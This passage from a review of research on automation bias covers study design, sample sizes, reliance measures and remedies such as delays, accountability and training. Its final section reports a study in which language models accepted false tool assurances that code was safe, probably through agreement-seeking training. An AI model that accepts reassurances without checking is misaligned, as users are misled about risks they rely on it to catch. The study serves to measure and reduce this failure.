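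observed percentage − sum = share who need both − share for whom either is enough

Here the difference is 57 − 55 = 2, so at least 2 percent of people follow wrong advice only when it comes first and checking is also tedious. If either cause alone is enough for another 5 percent, 7 percent need both.

The assumption behind this count could be wrong, because people who saw advice first in the experiments by Rader and colleagues sometimes moved away from it. If it is wrong, the count no longer holds, but the difference in percentage points is still useful in practice. Making checks easy would stop people from following 22 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice when the advice comes first (57 − 35) and 20 when it comes second (40 − 20), so an employer who could make checks easy in only one of these situations would start with the first.

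Percentages near 0 or 100 give misleading results on this scale. If people already follow 95 percent of wrong advice when checking is tedious, showing the advice first can't add another 15 points, and the two causes will seem to weaken each other. A pilot study can help researchers choose files that keep the percentages away from these limits.

### How many people the study needs

A main effect, such as the average effect of tedious checking, is the difference between one half of the data and the other. An interaction is the difference between two differences, each based on smaller groups. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman shows that the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect in a balanced experiment. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main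 effect's, so a study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it equally reliably.

The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. It falls to 4 if the two are the same size and to 1 if the interaction is twice as large. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half its size. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

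For the clerk's task, suppose each person judges a single file with wrong advice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction at the usual 5 percent level, the number of people needed in each of the four conditions is

7.84 × (sum of p × (1 − p) over the four conditions) / (interaction)²

where p is the share of wrong advice that people follow. The same formula gives the main effects if the result is divided by four.

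| Effect to detect | Size | People per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tedious checking | 21 points | 39 | 156 |
| Advice first | 16 points | 67 | 268 |
| Interaction, if 65% follow when both are present | 10 points | 671 | 2,684 |
| Interaction, if 57% follow when both are present | 2 points | about 17,100 | about 68,400 |

A study would need 68,400 people to tell 57 percent from 55, and no one will recruit that many for this purpose. Researchers should decide in advance how large an interaction must be to matter to them, and report the range of interaction sizes their data allow.

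Most published studies are too small to reliably detect the interactions they test. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that the median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18 percent. Mishra and colleagues report that explanations did not change the effect of showing the AI's separate ratings in their used-car experiment. But with 240 people in four equal groups, the experiment had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting only interactions of about 0.72 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

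In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment with confidence ratings, AI advice lowered the share of "I don't know" answers by 15.9 percentage points when participants were not paid for accuracy. With payment, the drop was 3.4 points larger (standard error 3.4). The data are compatible with anything from a drop 10 points larger to one 3 points smaller, which is too wide a range to show that payment and advice act separately. The experiment did detect an interaction for confidence. Advice raised the average rating by 46 points without payment and by 36 with it.

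Researchers can detect smaller interactions without recruiting thousands of people by observing each person under more than one condition. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found in simulations that such mixed designs raised the chance of detecting an interaction by 75 percent. In the clerk's task, each person judges four files with wrong advice at each level of checking effort. If a person's responses to different files have a correlation of 0.3, about 240 people in groups 1 to 4 would be enough to detect the 10-point interaction. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that tedious checking affects everyone about equally. Testing whether the interaction differs between the AI label and the human label would take about four times as many people.

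Each person should have the same advice order and the same label throughout the study. Someone who has just answered 20 files unaided may keep forming an answer before reading the advice, even when the advice comes first.

A theory that predicts a large interaction can be tested with fewer participants. If anchoring comes entirely from saving effort, a random number should have almost no influence when checking takes no effort. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, a study testing whether some condition removes an effect needs at least twice as many people per group as the study that first found it. If the condition removes only 70 percent of the effect, the new study needs four times as many per group. If the original study had 100 people in two groups, the follow-up would then need 800 people in four groups.

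### Time, clicks and eye movements

The final estimates show whether people followed wrong advice but not what they did beforehand. Researchers can also record how long people take, which claims they open and where they look.

Response time is the easiest measure to record but the hardest to interpret, because a clerk who answers in four seconds may have skipped the check or may have seen at a glance that the advice was right. To address this, psychologists sometimes fit a drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as evidence that builds up gradually until it reaches a boundary. *A race to belief* (2025) uses this type of model to study how university students choose between AI and human informants.

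The model uses choices and response times to estimate separately where the build-up of evidence starts, how fast it moves and how far apart the boundaries are. In a study of advice, a starting point close to the machine's answer would resemble anchoring, while boundaries close together would mean that a person decides on little evidence, as someone saving effort would. But the model was designed for quick decisions between two options, so it would suit a question such as "Do more than a quarter of the claims lack a signature?" better than an estimate that takes a minute of clicking.

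A log of which evidence people open is a more direct measure. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos they could watch, ask an AI assistant about, or both. In 41.9 percent of cases with AI available, they asked the AI without watching the part that contained the answer. In 25.5 percent, they watched that part without asking the AI. The gap was wider for long videos, where the evidence takes more work to find.

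People in the video study also checked more when the AI was deceptive. For short videos, they asked the AI and then checked the video in 7.9 percent of cases with a helpful AI and 15.7 percent with a deceptive one. For long videos, the figures were 9.9 and 13.8 percent. The smaller increase for long videos fits effort-saving, though a false answer about a long video may also be harder to recognise as suspicious.

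If a person can see the information only by clicking, a missing click is strong evidence that they did not check it. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments often opened readings without taking them in, so a click is much weaker evidence of checking.

Eye tracking has the same limit, even though it shows which part of a screen a person looked at. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* describes how a radiologist can overlook disease either by never examining the affected area or by examining it and failing to recognise the abnormality. Gaze data can distinguish these two errors, but they can't show why the radiologist failed to recognise the abnormality.

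In one experiment, 83 percent of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* states that all of the radiologists had looked at it, but Trafton Drew and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported only that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location. The radiologists had no advice from a machine, so looking at something without noticing it is not by itself evidence of automation bias. A study needs gaze data from people working without advice to find out whether advice makes this more common.

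Eye tracking also limits the size of a study and loses data. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, had three readers. It kept only cases in which the equipment had captured more than half of the reader's gaze in both sessions. Its main analysis covered only correct marks, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to wrong ones.

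| Measure | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Whether people slow down when the evidence contradicts the advice | What they were thinking about |
| Evidence opened | That a person skipped a necessary check | That a person understood what they opened |
| Eye movements | Whether a person looked at the contrary evidence | Whether they noticed it, or noticed it and deferred |
| Immediate questions about the evidence | Whether they can report what they saw | Whether they noticed it and then forgot |

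Questions about the evidence also reveal that the researchers are testing whether people look at it, so the researchers should ask these questions only after the last file.

### Inferring reliance from final answers

People in groups 1 and 2 never give an answer of their own, so nobody can observe whether they changed their minds. A method published in 2022 estimates this from questions that the same people, and others, answered without advice. It works for questions with a fixed set of answers.

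Some of the questions come with AI advice and some don't. From the questions without advice, a statistical model estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty. These give θ, the chance that a particular person would get a particular question right alone. The model then assumes that people keep their own answer when the AI agrees with it, and switch to the AI's answer with probability α when it doesn't. For a question with two possible answers:

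chance of giving the AI's answer when it is right = θ + (1 − θ) × α

chance of giving the AI's answer when it is wrong = (1 − θ) + θ × α

Suppose people would be right 70 percent of the time on their own, but when the AI gives a wrong answer, they give the same answer 44 percent of the time. They would have given that answer 30 percent of the time anyway, so the advice accounts for 14 points out of a possible 70, and α is 0.20. The share of correct answers lost is calculated the same way, but the model calculates α for each person and question. It also lets α depend on the person's likely confidence and the AI's confidence.

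When researchers tested the method on noisy photographs, they also ran a version in which other people answered before seeing the AI's advice. The reliance they inferred with the model followed the same pattern as the reliance they observed in this version. In both, people switched most often when they were unsure and the AI was confident.

The model can measure reliance but cannot identify the shortcut behind it. It assumes that people form their own answer and then decide whether to switch. Someone who copies the AI without looking at the question never forms an answer, but the model counts that person as switching at every disagreement. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption in their measure of reliance, and write that it is difficult to conceive of reliance without that assumption. The model also cannot represent someone who moves their estimate halfway towards the AI's number.

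Later models loosen these assumptions. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models how different forms of AI assistance change the weight people give to each piece of information. *Mix and Match* treats the population as a mixture of types, each with its own way of relying on AI, and infers the types from limited data. This could help distinguish a group in which a few people always copy the AI from one in which everyone follows it a little.

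In the clerk's task, researchers could fit such a model separately to files that are easy to check and files that are tedious to check. A higher α for the tedious files would mean that people rely more on the advice when checking is tedious. The researchers would still need the random-number group and the log of clicks to find out why.

### When wrong advice is rare

The laboratory system is wrong in one file in five, but an office might use one that is wrong in only one in a hundred. This difference affects whether people should check the advice, as well as what researchers can measure. With the figures used earlier to illustrate the checking rule, a check is worthwhile only if more than about 6.7 percent of the advice is wrong, so skipping it would be a mistake in the laboratory but reasonable in the office.

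Rare errors also make it hard to estimate how often people follow wrong advice. If clerks follow 40 percent of wrong advice, researchers need about 92 pieces of wrong advice to measure that figure to within 10 percentage points. If only 1 percent of the advice is wrong, they need about 9,200 files, and someone has to establish the correct answer for each. In medicine, the correct answer may not emerge for months, or at all.

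An organisation could insert files with known errors into ordinary work, as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. This gives researchers more errors to study, but it also raises the error rate that people experience, and staff who know about the test files may check more often. It is safer to run the laboratory study at several error rates, such as 20, 10 and 2 percent, tell people the rate each time, and see whether their behaviour changes as the checking rule predicts.

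Experience with a system can make people better or worse at catching its mistakes. After a year, one clerk may know that the system misreads faint signatures and check only those claims, while another may have stopped checking altogether. Laboratory participants rarely have such experience. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices, and seven simulated the AI.

An organisation can run some parts of the design in the workplace. It can randomly vary which staff see the advice first, or place the evidence beside the advice on some days and behind a link on others. Its software probably already records which files people open, but it usually lacks a group working without advice. If withholding the system from staff would be unsafe, a second clerk can assess a random sample of files without seeing the system's answers or the first clerk's.

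### What a report of bias should state

A report that a human–AI team shows automation bias or anchoring should state:

- what people saw, in what order, and whether they had already answered;
- how accurate the advice was on the cases used, what people heard about its accuracy, and what they believed;
- how often people followed and rejected right advice and wrong advice, as four separate counts;
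- how accurate people were alone, the machine alone and the two together, and how accurate the best possible combination of their answers would have been;
- how often people changed their answers without advice;
- how long a check took, how often it could reveal an error, and what people gained by being right;
- which evidence people opened, and whether they could report what it showed;
- the scale for any claim that two causes combine, when the researchers chose it, and the range of interactions that the data allow;
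- who took part, how well they knew the task and the system, and how often the system is wrong in ordinary use.

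## What countermeasures reveal about the cause

A remedy for over-reliance can also test its cause. For example, researchers can test for effort-saving by paying people for accuracy, and for anchoring by giving them extra time on uncertain cases. Any remedy may also make people reject more correct advice, so researchers have to count those rejections too.

### A pause before the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten,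 and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw an AI suggestion, with an explanation, as soon as the photograph appeared. In three other designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table combines these three designs.

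| Share of questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The second row is approximate. It follows from the first and third because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

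People followed wrong suggestions much less often when they had to wait, but their total accuracy hardly changed. Out of 100 questions, the AI was wrong on 25, and the delay produced about five more right answers on those and about four fewer on the other 75. At these rates, a delay improves accuracy only if more than about 21 percent of the advice is wrong. If only 5 percent were wrong, the delay would lower accuracy by almost 4 percentage points, unless people respond differently to a more reliable system.

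Even with the delay, wrong suggestions made people miss about 45 percent of the answers they would have got right alone, compared with 84 percent when the suggestion appeared at once. The benefit was less clear for the whole decision, which included choosing the replacement. There, people followed the AI's wrong answer 26 percent of the time with the delay and 30 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

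Participants rated their trust in the AI almost as highly with the delay (3.7 out of 5) as without it (3.9), so overtrust alone does not explain the improvement well. Studying the photograph first should reduce how often people follow wrong suggestions, whether the cause is effort-saving, anchoring or inattention.

Moving the pause to after the suggestion appears would help to separate these explanations. People would still have time to check, but the suggestion may already have anchored them. Rastogi and colleagues gave participants extra time only after showing them the AI's prediction, and in their larger experiment the extra time hardly helped. Forming a view first may matter more than having time, although the two studies used different tasks.

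Later attempts at forced pauses have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric judgments of violence risk, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. If these people follow advice because they dislike thinking hard, a pause gives them time to think without making them more motivated to do it.

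*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more encouraging trial from the same year by Everett and colleagues, which tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so doctors can form their own view first and still benefit from good advice.

### How a remedy for one shortcut can feed another

Remedies for one bias may set off another, as de Brito Duarte and Campos (2024) argue in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Delaying an AI's suggestion keeps it from anchoring people, but they may then stick to their own first answer, as the veterinary radiologists did. If the suggestion agrees with that answer, they may accept it without further thought. A complex explanation may take so much effort to follow that people give up checking. Availability may make another explanation seem plausible only because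 it reminds people of something familiar. The paper is a short review that illustrates these possibilities but doesn't measure how common they are.

Explanations, for example, can have opposite effects. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made answers easier to check, so people followed wrong ones less often. But an explanation can also give people another reason to accept an answer. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

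Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to measure both effects at once. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer, and about half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to that answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, each participant changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice did slightly more harm than good.

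Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of how explanations might lead to these changes. The numbers below measure, in standard deviations, how strongly the AI's perceived transparency was associated with harmful changes.

| Link between perceived transparency and harmful changes | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible for the result | +0.22 |
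| Total | +0.17 |

On this account, people who understand the AI's reasoning are better at resisting its errors, but they also trust it more and leave more of the responsibility to it, and the resulting harm outweighs the benefit of understanding. Perceived transparency had as strong a total association with helpful changes as with harmful ones, so it was linked to following the AI more in general rather than to telling good advice from bad.

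Random assignment supports much less of this. People who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rest depends on a questionnaire participants filled in after the task, when people who had followed the AI might have rated it competent to justify having done so. The direct benefit of transparency also appears only after adjusting for trust and responsibility. Without the adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful changes.

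Researchers could separate the two effects more directly by giving some people an explanation they can check and others one that sounds equally good but contains nothing to check. If the uncheckable explanation also makes people accept more advice, right or wrong, it works by persuasion. If only the checkable one helps people reject errors, it probably makes checking easier or more likely to succeed.

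### Accountability

Making people answer for their decisions should weaken two suspected causes of automation bias. It gives them more reason to check, because they face consequences for errors, and it makes it harder to think of checking as the machine's job. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-related errors when experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

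Mosier, Skitka and Heers describe an experiment in which professional pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports this link in both students and commercial pilots.

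Pilots already answer for the safety of an aircraft, so an experimenter may add little to their sense of responsibility, whereas students in a laboratory have almost nothing at stake to begin with. This would explain why assigned accountability helped only the students. The link with felt accountability is weaker evidence of a cause, because the researchers did not control who felt it. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, and pilots who have just checked everything may report feeling accountable because they did so.

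Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, much as some of Manzey and colleagues' students misremembered a reading. Accountability can give people a reason to check, but it may not help someone who believes a check confirmed the machine's advice.

### Training and warnings

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes should help those who trust it too much, and telling them to check it should help those who don't realise they need to. Skitka tested both kinds of message in a second flight-simulator experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about omission errors, commission errors and people's tendency to over-rely on such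 aids. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did reliably better than the others. The "Verify" prompt and the presence of a second crew member made no detectable difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

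Ordering students to check had only a weak effect, which suggests that most weren't following the aid simply because they thought checking was optional. The difference between the two kinds of error fits effort-saving. A student can catch a wrong instruction by looking at one gauge when the aid announces an event, but has to keep watching everything to catch an event the aid misses. Training may have persuaded students to do only the easier check. But students who were busy steering may also have been unable to watch everything, in which case they missed events because their attention was limited.

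Skitka does not report how the training affected responses to correct instructions, so the third group may have become better at spotting errors or just more reluctant to follow the aid.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggested that their training may be a reason. But the academy selects its cadets, and they also differ from the public in age and education, so these differences could also explain the result. Researchers could test the effect of training more fairly by giving it to a random half of the cadets and comparing them with the rest.

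Even a randomised trial can leave the mechanism unclear if it combines several remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a "nudge" on 72 doctors with AI training. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which led the trial, the nudge combined the AI's overall accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The overall figure could correct too much trust, while the signal could help doctors see which answers were most worth checking. Comparing doctors who get both with doctors who get neither cannot show which part matters.

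### Language models that rely on tools

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, applied similar remedies to language models. The models classified code as safe or vulnerable using notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes were true, while others falsely claimed that a safeguard was present or missing. The prompt included enough code to show that these claims were wrong.

The most heavily tested model, deepseek-chat, detected 75 percent of vulnerable code when given true notes about the code's operations, but 64 percent when given false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, its accuracy on safe code rose from 67 to 79 percent, apparently because the alarms directed its analysis to the safeguard. Seven other models from four companies showed the same asymmetry on average.

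By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When a separate prompt asked the model to check every note, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances. The model could therefore usually detect a false assurance, but often did not unless asked to check. Liu and Gao call this a "failure to look", but say their study does not demonstrate it directly.

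They then changed how the notes appeared. The table shows deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable code with false assurances.

| Change | Similar remedy for people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | A warning | Rose from 64% to 82%, but only from 38% to 45% on new code |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | Evidence beside the advice | No effect |
| Ask for a verdict before showing the notes | Answering first | Rose by 5 points |
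| Check the notes separately and list those the code contradicts | An independent checker | Rose from 54% to 66% on new code |

The smaller gain from the warning on new code could be due to chance. Liu and Gao chose the warning because it was the best of four changes on the first set of code, and a remedy chosen this way often looks better than it is. They fixed the design of the separate check before testing it on new code, and it did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. In a second model, the gain was only 6 points and could have been due to chance.

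Asking for a verdict first did little against false assurances, but it made true notes slightly more useful. The prompt also included a warning that the tool was sometimes wrong and a request for quotations from the code, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of order. The standard prompt described the analysis as exact for the code shown. Accepting a false assurance was therefore partly a reasonable response to the prompt, just as Rastogi and colleagues' participants had reason to follow an AI whose accuracy the researchers had overstated. But the description also covered the alarms, so it doesn't explain why assurances did more harm.

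Language models can over-rely on assurances even though they don't get tired or bored. Researchers therefore can't conclude that people are saving effort just because they accept an assurance without checking it. This doesn't weaken the evidence from experiments in which people relied on AI less when checking became easier, because those experiments changed how much effort checking took. People and language models may make the same error for different reasons. Liu and Gao suggest, for example, that training models to agree with users could make the models accept reassuring statements more readily.

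The models also had all the code in front of them, so they did not have to search for evidence. They are closer to a student who opens a gauge but does not take in the reading than to one who never opens it. For now, the models' behaviour only resembles automation bias in people and is weak evidence about the human cause.

One version of the effort explanation could apply to both people and models. In Lieder's model, people stop thinking when another step isn't worth the effort, and extra steps take a machine more computation too. If that is why models accept false assurances, allowing them more reasoning should help. When Liu and Gao tested one DeepSeek model, false assurances lowered its accuracy by 11 points with reasoning mode off and did not lower it with the mode on. But turning the mode on also made the model much more likely to call any code vulnerable (69 percent of the time without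 notes, compared with 36 percent with the mode off), which left less room for an assurance to change the verdict. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning in small steps and measure the effect of false assurances at each level.
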